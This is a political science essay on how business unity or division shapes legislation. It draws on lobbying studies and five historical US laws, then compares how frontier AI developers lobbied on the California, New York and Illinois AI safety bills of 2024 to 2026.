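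There is much less evidence on the very rich. Someone at the 90th percentile had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Enns's example of a family at that level in 2022 is two public school teachers in Bakersfield, California. Gilens and Page knew this was a weakness and argued that the views of the affluent were a reasonable stand-in for those of the very rich. In a 2011 survey with 13 policy questions, the views of the top 2% correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10% and at 0.69 with those of the average respondent.

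But only 76 people in that survey were in the top 2%, and an income of $350,000 was enough to qualify. Gilens and Page also reasoned that using the affluent as an imperfect stand-in would understate the influence of the truly wealthy. That follows only if billionaires want roughly what the affluent want, but more strongly. Billionaires disagree with each other about AI. Moskovitz funds safety groups, while Andreessen backs their opponents. A survey of affluent professionals can't show which of the two a senator listens to.

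The data also limit what either side can claim about the wording of laws, because every proposal in them was prominent enough for a national survey to ask about it. Gilens and Page note that if the public has little influence on such issues, it is unlikely to have much on more technical ones. Enns's more favourable result comes from the same survey questions, and neither analysis included anything as obscure as a compute threshold.

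## What happens when an industry is united and when it is split: evidence from past laws

In *American Business and Political Power*, Smith (2000) studied 2,364 issues from 1953 to 1996 on which American business was united, and concluded that business lost in Congress unless the public backed it. He came close to arguing the opposite of the intuitive view that business is most powerful when every company wants the same thing.

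### When all of business agrees

Political scientists had long disagreed about the power of business when Smith took up the question. According to *The new political science of corporate power* (Vogel, 1987), some treated business as one interest group among many, whose power varied with public opinion and the economy. Others saw it as a "kind of private government" that no rival could match. If the second group was right, a united business community should have won regardless of what voters thought.

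Smith used the positions of the US Chamber of Commerce to find out when business was united. The Chamber's members include large and small companies from nearly every industry, so it avoids positions that would anger many of them. When it takes a firm stand, most of business probably agrees. This method leaves out issues that concern a single industry or divide industries.

Smith then looked at why Congress sided with the Chamber more often in some years than in others. Business was united on every issue in the study, so unity can't explain the difference. The Chamber did better when surveys showed that the public was more conservative and viewed corporations more favourably, and when elections had put more Republicans in Congress. Corporate campaign money and the state of the economy were much weaker predictors.

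His explanation is that the issues that unite business, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also get the most media attention. Voters learn where their representatives stand, and candidates offer them a real choice. Business unity also tends to prompt opposition from unions, environmentalists and consumer groups.

Some of this is "public backing" only in a loose sense. Companies help pay for the campaigns of the Republicans who later side with them, and voters may have elected those Republicans because of a recession or a war. Smith also found that corporations gain the most influence over legislation by working with think tanks and similar organisations to change what Americans believe government should do. If they succeed, Congress may be following an opinion that business helped create.

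Gilens and Page remarked that cohesion among business groups adds to their power, which is a reasonable inference, but they didn't test it. Smith's finding doesn't contradict their remark. Business was united on every issue he studied and on nearly all of those Gilens and Page studied, so neither study could compare united business with divided business.

The two studies conflict more over the public. Smith found that public opinion mattered, while Gilens and Page found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Both could still be right, because Smith used the mood of the whole public and so couldn't separate average citizens from the affluent.

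Smith's result is a poor guide to most frontier AI safety rules. A duty that binds five developers doesn't unite business in his sense, because retailers, hospitals and banks have little reason to get involved. The developers could all oppose it without attracting the attention that, in his account, lets voters decide the outcome.

### Ninety-eight issues chosen at random

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2008) wanted a sample of what lobbyists actually work on, rather than the famous fights that most studies of lobbying start from, which are unusual almost by definition. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, giving those that filed more reports a greater chance of selection, and asked a staff lobbyist at each one to name the last federal issue they had dealt with. The 98 issues ranged from trade with China to payments for clinical social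 workers in nursing facilities.

The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed each issue for four years. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", whether or not its members worked together, and found 214 sides. About 40% of the 2,221 advocates were government officials, who usually worked for a particular outcome themselves.

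For each organisation, they recorded lobbying spending, campaign contributions, membership, financial assets and the number of its lobbyists who had recently held senior government jobs. They then checked whether organisations with more of each resource were more likely to get what they wanted. The correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The highest was for the assets of business corporations.

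The side whose members together had more of a given resource won between 45% and 56% of the time, depending on the resource. Sides that spent more on lobbying won 52% of the time, and those that gave more in campaign contributions won 47%. According to the synopsis of the published book, *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), resources explain less than 5% of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts.

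The status quo was a much better predictor. Policy was unchanged on 68 of the 98 issues after two years, and on 58 after four. But when policy did change, the change was usually large (27 issues, against 13 with modest changes). Policy changed only slightly more often on prominent issues than on obscure ones, and that difference could be due to chance. Culpepper's theory of quiet politics is about who wins, not how often policy changes, so this doesn't refute it. Attention might lead a legislature to reject a change that business wants as easily as to pass one that voters want.

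Baumgartner and colleagues don't conclude that money is useless. They give several reasons why its effect is hard to see:

- Rich groups often ally with poor ones. Telephone companies that wanted to end a 3% excise tax paid for the whole campaign and recruited consumer and Mexican-American groups to give it a public face. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so an alliance like this weakens any link between an organisation's wealth and its success.
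- Opponents match each other. Where one side had a lot of resources, the other usually did too.
- Earlier victories are already in the law. Banks kept winning fights over federal student loans because the existing system already paid them to make loans that the government guaranteed.

Congress did end that system in 2010, after the book came out, so an advantage built into the status quo can still be lost.

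When one side had far more money than the other, it did seem to help, at least in defending existing policy. Defenders had a large advantage on seven issues, and policy stayed the same on six of them. The side that wanted change had a large advantage on 12 issues, and policy changed on five of them. That is 42%, almost the same as the 41% rate across all 98 issues, although Baumgartner and colleagues present these results as a sign that the wealthier side tends to win. The figures suggest that money is more useful for blocking change than for achieving it, though 19 issues are too few to settle the question.

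Money mattered somewhat more in their statistical model. With other factors held fixed, moving from the 20th to the 80th percentile in resources raised defenders' chance of keeping existing policy for two years from 76% to 94%. It raised challengers' chance of getting a change from 17% to 32%. Both effects faded over four years.

The executive branch mattered more. The status quo had an 88% chance of surviving two years when the administration didn't push for change and a 29% chance when it did. For example, drug companies opposed a trade bill provision that would let African countries use cheap generic AIDS drugs. Congress dropped the provision, but President Clinton introduced it by executive order. Presidents may choose fights they expect to win, however, and the administration actively sought change on only 12 of the issues.

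### Do lobbies matter or not?

These findings seem to conflict with Gilens and Page, whose index of organised groups predicted policy fairly well. They could both be true if, as Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) suggests, the positions of a few entrenched groups influence policy while the total resources on each side cancel out.

Baumgartner and colleagues had already tested something very similar to this solution. They counted how many of the top 25 lobbies in *Fortune*'s rankings, which Gilens also used, were on each side of an issue, and found no relationship between the count and success. On 17 issues, members of the top 25 opposed each other. Gilens and Page's index accounts for such opposition but a simple count of allies doesn't, which may explain part of the difference in results.

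The samples differ even more. Business interests were on opposing sides of most of the 98 issues Baumgartner's team studied, but almost never in Gilens and Page's data. The team included whatever lobbyists were working on, not only questions that reached a national poll. In this more ordinary politics, a dispute between OpenAI and Anthropic over a bill is not unusual.

The kind of opponent also mattered. Business beat unions on nine of the 11 issues where they clashed. It won nine and lost seven against coalitions of citizen groups with unions or professional associations. The coalitions' record is encouraging for AI safety groups if they can find allies, but it covers only 16 issues.

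Averages like these can't show how a split affects a bill while legislators are writing it. Five well-known federal fights can, at least roughly.

### Meat and tobacco: laws the biggest companies could accept

By 1906 the big Chicago meatpackers, including Armour, Swift and Morris, had been under federal inspection for 15 years. Under an 1891 law, taxpayers paid for it, and most of the money went to inspecting large plants. Newman (2024), in *Playing the Defense*, writes that the government's seal helped the packers charge more, but they also bore the loss when inspectors condemned diseased animals. Many smaller rivals avoided inspection altogether.

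Local slaughterhouses were losing business to the Chicago packers' cheap refrigerated beef. *The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection* (Libecap, 1991) traces the 1891 meat inspection law partly to the concerns of these slaughterhouses and of farmers who sold livestock to the packers.

Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* appeared in February 1906. He had meant to expose the treatment of workers, but readers were more disturbed by what might be in their food, and meat sales fell. National opinion polls didn't exist yet, but the historian Louise Carroll Wade writes in *The Problem with Classroom Use of Upton Sinclair's The Jungle* that the public's reaction led Senator Albert Beveridge to call for tougher regulation and forced Congress to pay attention.

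Beveridge's bill required inspection of meat sold across state lines or abroad, let the Agriculture Department set sanitary rules and charged the packers for inspection. The Senate passed it in May. The packers then worked with two allies on the House Agriculture Committee, James Wadsworth and William Lorimer, on a replacement that shifted the cost of inspection back to taxpayers. Thomas Wilson of Morris & Co. told the committee that the government could send as many inspectors as it wanted, provided the packers didn't have to pay. He also asked Congress to require inspection of smaller firms.

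The Senate gave way in late June. The packers got taxpayer funding for inspection, and the final law left out Beveridge's requirement to print dates on cans. But inspection became compulsory, and the sanitary rules stayed. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Congress attached the revised measure to an agricultural spending bill, which is harder to defeat than a standalone bill.

The historian Gabriel Kolko argued in 1963 that the big meatpackers had welcomed regulation because it hurt their small competitors. Newman agrees that they benefited but disputes that this was their motive. He argues that other people proposed the law and the packers lobbied defensively until they could accept it. The same distinction between benefiting from a law and seeking it applies to AI developers that endorse a bill late.

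Newman is a fellow of the Mises Institute, which promotes free markets, and his politics show in his writing. He sees self-interest in almost every reformer, and he maintains that the packers improved the food supply even though he reports that they secretly sold condemned meat in the 1890s. His account of who paid for inspection doesn't depend on these views. Public anger got the law passed, but the packers decided one of its most expensive details.

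The tobacco industry split much more openly a century later. The 2009 Tobacco Control Act gave the Food and Drug Administration power to regulate cigarettes. Philip Morris, which sold about half of all American cigarettes, supported the law, while its main rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed it. Critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act" because its advertising limits and approval requirements for new products would make it hard for rivals to catch up with Philip Morris.

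This looks like a textbook case of raising rivals' costs, but the company's own documents show a broader motive. In *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005), Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone found that the company hoped regulation would make it appear legitimate and responsible and improve its position in lawsuits. Its bad reputation had been hurting its share price, political influence and employees' morale.

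Philip Morris's support didn't produce a law quickly. The Supreme Court ruled in 2000 that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, and the company was backing legislation within a few years. A bill passed the House in 2008 despite a veto threat from President George W. Bush. It passed the Senate 79 to 17 and became law only after the 2008 election brought in President Obama and larger Democratic majorities. Polls on FDA regulation varied with the wording, and few voters were thinking about the issue during the financial crisis.

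Philip Morris won concessions in return for its support. The act banned candy and fruit flavours but exempted menthol, by far the most popular flavour, and it barred the FDA from banning cigarettes or cutting their nicotine to zero. Negotiators reportedly exempted menthol to keep the company's support. But the exemption greatly benefited Lorillard, one of the law's loudest opponents, which owned Newport, the best-selling menthol brand.

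### Climate and guns: bills that failed in the Senate

The Waxman–Markey climate bill had more corporate support than the tobacco act. It would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. General Electric, Duke Energy, DuPont and other large firms had joined environmental groups in the US Climate Action Partnership to design this kind of law. The Chamber of Commerce, the main oil lobby and much of the coal industry fought the bill.

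The supporters' influence shows in the text. Obama had campaigned on auctioning all the permits, but the House bill gave about 85% of them away at first, many to electric utilities and heavy industry. The sponsors also cut the emissions target for 2020 from 20% below 2005 levels to 17%. The House passed the bill by 219 to 212 in June 2009. Senate leaders gave up on their own version in July 2010 without a floor vote because they couldn't find the 60 votes needed to end debate.

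Most Americans told pollsters they favoured regulating greenhouse gases, but in a Pew survey in January 2009 global warming ranked last of 20 priorities. The political scientist Theda Skocpol argued in *Naming the Problem* (2013) that environmental leaders had relied too much on deals with companies and done too little to organise voters across the country. Meanwhile, conservative activists were making it politically risky for Republicans to compromise.

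The economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode put more weight on the opposing companies. In *The Social Cost of Lobbying over Climate Policy* (2019), they used share prices to work out which firms expected to gain or lose from the bill, and estimated that lobbying cut its chance of becoming law from 55% to 42%. Lobbying was more effective for firms that expected to lose than for those that expected to gain. The estimate depends on how well investors understood the bill, but it fits Baumgartner's evidence that money is more useful for defending the status quo.

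Corporate support also proved fragile. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left the partnership in February 2010, partly because they disliked how the House had divided the permits. They had supported a climate law in principle without committing to any particular bill.

Public opinion was far more lopsided on background checks for gun buyers, with polls finding that close to 90% of Americans supported universal checks. Licensed dealers already had to check buyers' records. After a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut in December 2012, Senators Joe Manchin and Pat Toomey proposed an amendment to extend the checks to private sales at gun shows and through advertisements. In April 2013 the amendment got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed.

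As concessions, the sponsors had already exempted transfers between family members and friends and made it a crime for officials to build a national gun registry. One gun-rights group endorsed the compromise and then withdrew its support. The National Rifle Association opposed it throughout.

This case is a weak test of whether an industry decides what becomes law, because gun makers had relatively little at stake in private sales and most of the pressure came from a membership group. The political scientist Matthew Lacombe argues in *Firepower* (2021) that the association's strength comes less from money than from decades of work to make gun ownership part of its members' identity. Members who think this way will write to their senators and remember how those senators voted.

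Support for the background-check amendment was also weaker than the polls suggested. After the vote, Pew found that 47% of Americans were angry or disappointed about the result, while 39% were relieved or happy. Many people who liked background checks evidently didn't mind that this measure failed, perhaps because they distrusted its sponsors or worried about what might come next. Polls on AI safety rules may overstate support in the same way.

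### Stablecoins: an industry that wanted a law

The GENIUS Act of 2025 set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must hold a dollar of safe assets for each dollar of tokens and disclose their reserves every month. Most of the cryptocurrency industry wanted the law because it would make stablecoins more acceptable to banks, shops and investors.

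Few voters were asking for it. In a 2024 Pew survey, 17% of Americans said they had ever used or invested in cryptocurrency, and 63% had little or no confidence that it was safe and reliable.

The industry had spent heavily to get politicians' attention. The super PAC Fairshake and two affiliates, funded mainly by the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections. They spent roughly $130 million of it on congressional races, including about $40 million to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Brown, a critic of the industry who chaired the Banking Committee, lost by less than four points.

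Trump carried Ohio by 11 points, so Brown might have lost anyway, but other senators had to consider the possibility that the industry's money had beaten him. Most of the advertisements didn't mention cryptocurrency, so the industry could threaten politicians without starting a public argument about its products. This avoided the problem Schattschneider described, that campaigning draws more people into a conflict.

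The Senate passed the bill 68 to 30 in June 2025, with 18 Democrats joining most Republicans. Two of those Democrats, Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin, had each benefited from about $10 million of the industry's spending in 2024. But the super PACs chose candidates they already expected to be friendly, so those two votes don't show that the money changed anyone's mind. Trump, who had courted the industry as a candidate, signed the bill in July.

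Even so, the industry had to make concessions. Democrats blocked the bill in May and let it proceed only after changes, including tighter limits on large technology companies issuing their own coins. Banks, worried about losing deposits, also wanted a ban on issuers paying interest, and the law includes one. Exchanges soon argued that they could still pay customers "rewards", which reopened the fight with the banks.

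### The five cases compared

| Case | Companies' positions | Public opinion | Salience | Trigger | Outcome | Main changes to the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meat Inspection Act, 1906 | Big packers opposed the first bill, then accepted the rewrite | No polls; widespread disgust | Very high | *The Jungle* | Passed | Taxpayers pay for inspection; no dates on cans |
| Tobacco Control Act, 2009 | Market leader for, main rivals against | Mixed, depending on wording | Low to moderate | 2008 election | Passed | Menthol exempt; no power to ban cigarettes |
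| Waxman–Markey, 2009–2010 | Deeply split | Favourable but shallow | Moderate; low priority | 2008 election | Passed House, died in Senate | Most permits free at first; weaker 2020 target |
| Background checks, 2013 | Manufacturers had little at stake; gun owners' lobby against | About 90% for | Very high | Sandy Hook shooting | 54 votes, needed 60 | Family and friends exempt; registry ban |
| GENIUS Act, 2025 | Crypto firms for; banks wanted limits | Little demand, much distrust | Low | 2024 election and campaign spending | Passed | No interest from issuers; limits on technology companies |

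The table has more columns than passed or failed bills, so it offers some support for almost any theory. For example, the meat case suggests that salience matters, while the gun case suggests that it doesn't. The ratings for salience and public opinion are also judgements, especially for 1906.

The selection also leaves out the most common kind of case, bills that never reach a vote or make national news. All five measures here did both. A bill that a united industry killed in a subcommittee before it drew public attention would be better evidence for the business view, but much harder to find. The selection also includes no law that passed while a united industry still opposed it, since the packers had dropped their opposition by the time Congress voted. Adding the car safety laws of the 1960s might change the findings.

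The president supported all five measures in the table, and three passed. The other two failed in the Senate, where 41 senators can block most bills and each coal or rural state has as many votes as California.

### What a split makes possible

When a large company supports a bill, legislators have an answer to the charge that the bill will destroy the industry. The company also knows how the product works and will explain which duties are practical. Philip Morris helped in both ways with the tobacco act. Its support made the act easier to pass once Democrats had the votes, but supporters had to wait years for those votes.

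When some companies in an industry support a bill, others can still oppose it. The coal and oil companies needed only enough senators to block the climate bill, and Duke Energy's endorsement didn't change the interests of a senator from a coal state. Whether the opponents still control a veto point matters more than how many companies are on each side.

Companies that support a bill can also demand concessions, because a sponsor who loses their support loses the best argument for the bill. The menthol exemption and the free permits both went to companies that were already taking part in negotiations. The packers won taxpayer funding without offering any early support, which suggests that a company can get concessions just as well by threatening to block a bill, provided it has allies on the committee handling it.

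A bill can also pass without a split in the industry. The meatpackers and the public both came to support the 1906 meat inspection law, for different reasons, and most of the crypto industry wanted the GENIUS Act. A split is likely to matter most when the public is mildly favourable, officials in power already want to act and the remaining opponents can't block the vote. Those conditions are easier to meet in state legislatures than in Congress. In California, New York and Illinois, an ordinary bill needs only a majority in each chamber and the governor's signature, so the same disagreement among AI developers should produce more laws there.

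## Frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, 2024–2026

In February 2024 California State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047, which Phillips-Robins and Singer call the first bill in the country to focus on extreme risks from frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, but by July 2026 California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a frontier AI law milder than SB 1047. Mostly the same companies lobbied on each bill, so the differences in outcome help show what mattered besides which companies lobbied.

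### SB 1047 and its opponents

The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), before training a model, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have had to hire an outside auditor. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers meant to train a model covered by the bill. If a model caused harm, the state could have fined its developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence.

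Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, Meta registered "concerns" and IBM opposed it outright, according to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The Nation (2024) reported that Microsoft was officially neutral but preferred a national law. OpenAI took no public position until August, when it opposed the bill, saying that serious AI risks were a national security matter for the federal government. *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211* asked whether OpenAI would then support an otherwise identical federal law. It also pointed out that OpenAI's opposition was hard to reconcile with claims that the bill would give it a permanent monopoly.

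Investors campaigned harder than most developers. The American Prospect reported that Andreessen Horowitz hired a lobbyist close to Newsom and that the start-up incubator Y Combinator hired its first lobbyist in California. Both said they were defending small companies, but both owned stakes in OpenAI.

Anthropic's position was "support if amended". In a letter to legislators, the company objected to penalties for breaking safety rules before any harm had occurred. It wanted developers to write their own safety plans and to share liability if a catastrophe followed from a plan that fell short of best practice. Lovely reports in *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* that on August 15 Anthropic got most of what it had asked for. The amended bill limited civil penalties to cases where a model had caused catastrophic harm or posed an imminent risk to public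 safety. It also dropped a planned regulator, the Frontier Model Division, but kept a smaller state board.

Another amendment replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care". Kohler and Klaus (2024) explain in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that developers must already take reasonable care under ordinary injury law, so the bill mostly spelled out how to meet an existing duty.

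Lovely cites the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen's reading that Anthropic had also wanted weaker whistleblower protections, optional audits and no customer checks by cloud companies, but didn't get them. The company then told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", stopping just short of an endorsement. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the bill on August 26.

The trade associations continued to oppose the bill. On August 23 the California Chamber of Commerce told Assembly members in its *Floor Alert* (2024) that no amount of fine-tuning could fix it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all belonged to TechNet, which also opposed the bill, so treating TechNet's letters as its members' views would wrongly count Anthropic as an opponent.

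### The rival polls

The Chamber of Commerce commissioned a poll of more than 1,000 likely voters between August 9 and 12, 2024. The poll found 28% in favour of SB 1047, 46% against and 26% neutral. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found 59% support in July, 65% in early August and 70% later in August. A May poll for the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, one of the bill's sponsors, found 77% support.

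The Chamber's question described a new state agency that would decide how companies could develop AI models. It said that companies might leave California and take jobs with them, and that small start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying "state bureaucrats". But the bill applied only to developers that spent more than $100 million training a model. The AI Policy Institute's question said that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they "did not take appropriate precautions". This wording is much closer to the bill's text but includes no argument against the bill.

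A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that the Chamber's question was badly biased and the other was much fairer. That seems right, although the journalist who obtained the Chamber's results, Garrison Lovely, openly sympathised with the bill.

A gap of up to 42 points in one month suggests that most Californians had no settled view of SB 1047 and were reacting to what the pollster had just told them. In R. Douglas Arnold's terms, the polls measured potential preferences. Even the Chamber's version didn't produce a majority against the bill. Still, a governor reading these polls could reasonably conclude that a veto would do him little political harm, especially as term limits barred him from seeking another term.

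### Pelosi, other members of Congress and the veto

Eight Democratic members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom on August 15, asking him to veto the bill if it passed. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, organised the letter. She had argued separately that the science of AI safety was "still in its infancy". Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, publicly opposed the bill the next day. The American Prospect could find no earlier case of her opposing a fellow Democrat's state bill.

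Lofgren and two other signers who represented parts of Silicon Valley, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, had together received more than $2.7 million over their careers from leading AI companies, AI investors and their employees. That figure counts only each member's 20 largest contributors. Pelosi's household owned between $16 million and $80 million in Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia shares and options. These interests are large, but members from Silicon Valley would have had reasons to defend its main industry even without donations.

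State legislators were not persuaded. An earlier version of the bill had passed the Senate 32 to 1, and the first count in the Assembly on August 28 was 41 to 9. Despite these margins, the decision was effectively Newsom's, because California's legislature hadn't overridden a veto since 1979.

In his veto message of September 29, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model, whether or not it was used in a risky setting. He wrote that any framework should rest on evidence about how AI's capabilities and risks were developing.

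The governor rejected two of the opponents' main arguments, that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave national security risks to others. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress didn't act. OpenAI got the veto it wanted, although the governor dismissed its main public reason for wanting it.

### From the expert group to SB 53

Newsom asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, head of the Carnegie Endowment, to lead a working group on frontier models. Li had argued against SB 1047. The group published its report in June 2025, and the next month Wiener rewrote SB 53, a smaller bill he had already introduced, to follow the report.

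Much of the report went more or less straight into the bill:

- The group wanted developers to disclose their risks and how they reduce them. SB 53 required published safety plans and a report on each new model.
- It recommended compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. SB 53 provided for both.
- It suggested protecting employees who report dangers that break no law. SB 53 covered catastrophic dangers as well as legal violations.
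- It advised building in a way to change the thresholds. SB 53 let the attorney general update the definition of a covered developer.

The group also stressed independent evaluation, and the July bill soon gained a requirement for outside audits from 2030.

Amendments on September 5 narrowed the bill, and the Assembly committee lists more than a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". The amendments removed the audits, whistleblower protection for contractors, and the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they used internally. The attorney general lost the power to change the bill's scope, and a state department could only advise the legislature on such changes. The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, and the revenue threshold for the main duties rose from $100 million to $500 million.

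The committee doesn't record who asked for each change. In a joint letter, the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and a third trade association thanked Wiener for the amendments but still opposed the bill unless he amended it further. They wanted 60 days to correct violations without a penalty, no special whistleblower rules for AI, and clear limits on a developer's responsibility once someone else had modified its model. They got none of these. They also objected to exempting smaller companies, and quoted the working group's warning against thresholds based on a developer's size.

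Anthropic backed SB 53. Its letter praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of the "prescriptive technical mandates" in SB 1047, and said that it would formalise what Anthropic and many rivals already did. Anthropic is not on the list of supporters that the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025) verified on September 9, but it is on the Assembly committee's list two days later, so it seems to have registered its support after the audits were removed from the bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta do not appear on either list as supporters or opponents. OpenAI had written to Newsom in August asking California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements in place of its own rules. The final bill allows this for federal rules that are at least as strict.

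The Senate voted 37 to 0 for the bill in May, before Wiener added the safety plans. The Assembly's vote in September, which the Senate analysts recorded as 45 to 7, is therefore better evidence of how much support the bill had. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 can't fully explain why he signed SB 53. He had criticised SB 1047 for covering only the largest models, but SB 53 uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test that leaves out still more developers. The more obvious difference is that SB 53 burdens developers less. SB 1047's first-offence fine could have reached at least $10 million for any covered model (10% of $100 million), while SB 53 caps each violation at $1 million and has no liability, shutdown or audit provisions. But Newsom now also had a report from experts he had chosen. Because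 the lighter bill and the expert approval came together, it's impossible to tell from this case alone how much each mattered.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025 than the one California was considering. It would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of an incident causing more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The bill applied to companies that had spent at least $100 million in total on training, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

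No leading developer had publicly endorsed that version. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said it was too broad and its fines were too heavy. Trade associations opposed it, and a super PAC with money from AI investors later campaigned against one of its sponsors, Assemblymember Alex Bores.

Hochul negotiated changes with the sponsors before signing the bill in December 2025. The changes removed the bar on deployment, lowered the fines to $1 million and $3 million, and adopted California's computing and revenue thresholds. Others were less favourable to developers. CSIS found that the final text lowered the number of deaths or serious injuries that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50 and added loss of control to the risks that developers must address. Both of these changes also matched California's law, so Hochul seems to have wanted consistency between the states as well as a lighter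 burden on developers. New York kept its 72-hour deadline for reporting most incidents, which is shorter than California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

It is less clear who removed the audits. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says that New York initially passed an audit requirement that was "quietly stripped" after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence. But when Phillips-Robins and Singer compared the bills in July 2025, a month after the New York vote, they found no audit requirement in RAISE. If they are right, legislators had already removed it, so Hochul's negotiations can't be the reason, though industry pressure at an earlier stage could be.

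Both developers became more favourable. Anthropic welcomed the signed law, and OpenAI later cited its work with New York's lawmakers as evidence that it supported safety legislation.

### Illinois

OpenAI and Anthropic took opposite sides in Illinois in April 2026. OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have shielded any developer that had published a safety plan from liability for harm it hadn't caused "intentionally or recklessly". In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, said that courts usually don't consider state of mind when an activity is highly dangerous. The bill also had no means of enforcing the safety plan. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called its approach "pretty indefensible".

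OpenAI said the bill would reduce serious risks while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and supported another, SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability for models that cause a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

SB 315, which its sponsors announced on May 13, became Illinois's frontier law instead of either of those bills. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reports that industry lobbyists had urged legislators to help build a "de facto" national standard on the California and New York model. An OpenAI representative had told a Senate committee in April that the three states could lead together, although the company still preferred a federal law. This position was very different from the one OpenAI had taken on SB 1047. OpenAI and Anthropic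 both supported SB 315. WIRED's *Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill* cites AI safety experts who said it would be the country's leading check on the power of the major AI companies.

Illinois's SB 315 requires an independent audit every year, which neither California nor New York does. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, says that New York requires one audit when a developer first becomes large enough. However, a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), finds no comparable requirement in New York's law, and CSIS agrees.

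TechNet objected that private auditors would make subjective judgements without national standards. SCETV's *Illinois lawmakers pass legislation on AI regulation, insurance rates* reported that a start-up group, the American Innovators Network, made much the same complaint. The law's $500 million revenue threshold, however, would exempt nearly all start-ups. The House passed the bill unanimously on May 27, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it.

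Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois AI safety law on July 6. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement in January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Its fines match those in New York's law.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, pointed out that the auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own safety plan. A company could therefore take every precaution it promised, pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Outside tests of the model itself would be harder for a developer to prepare for, but the law doesn't require them.

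In September 2026 Newsom signed two 2025 California bills on AI auditing, AB 1405 and SB 813. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with the state and follow conduct rules. SB 813 would have let AI developers volunteer for certification by state-approved private bodies in return for some protection from lawsuits. In that form, neither bill would have compelled a developer to accept an audit, so the two are a poor test of who can impose duties on developers. They do address TechNet's complaint that nobody had set standards for auditors.

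### Who won on passage, and who won on content

| Bill | Developers for | Developers and industry groups against | Public opinion | Key officials | Outcome | Heaviest duty enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | xAI's Musk; Anthropic mildly favourable after amendments | OpenAI, Google, IBM; investors; trade associations (Meta had concerns) | 28% to 77% for, depending on wording | Wiener for; Pelosi and Newsom against | Vetoed, September 2024 | None |
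| California SB 53 | Anthropic | Trade associations | Most polls had favoured the stricter SB 1047 | Wiener, Newsom, working group | Signed, September 2025 | Published safety plan that the developer must follow |
| New York RAISE Act | Anthropic and OpenAI favourable to final version | Investors; trade associations | National majorities for AI safety rules | Bores, Hochul | Signed after amendment, December 2025 | Safety plan; incident reports within 72 hours |
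| Illinois SB 3444 | OpenAI | Anthropic | Polls on SB 1047 had favoured liability | None prominent | Not enacted | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | OpenAI, Anthropic | TechNet; start-up group | 89% nationally for independent review | Edly-Allen, Didech, Pritzker | Signed, July 2026 | Annual outside audit of compliance |

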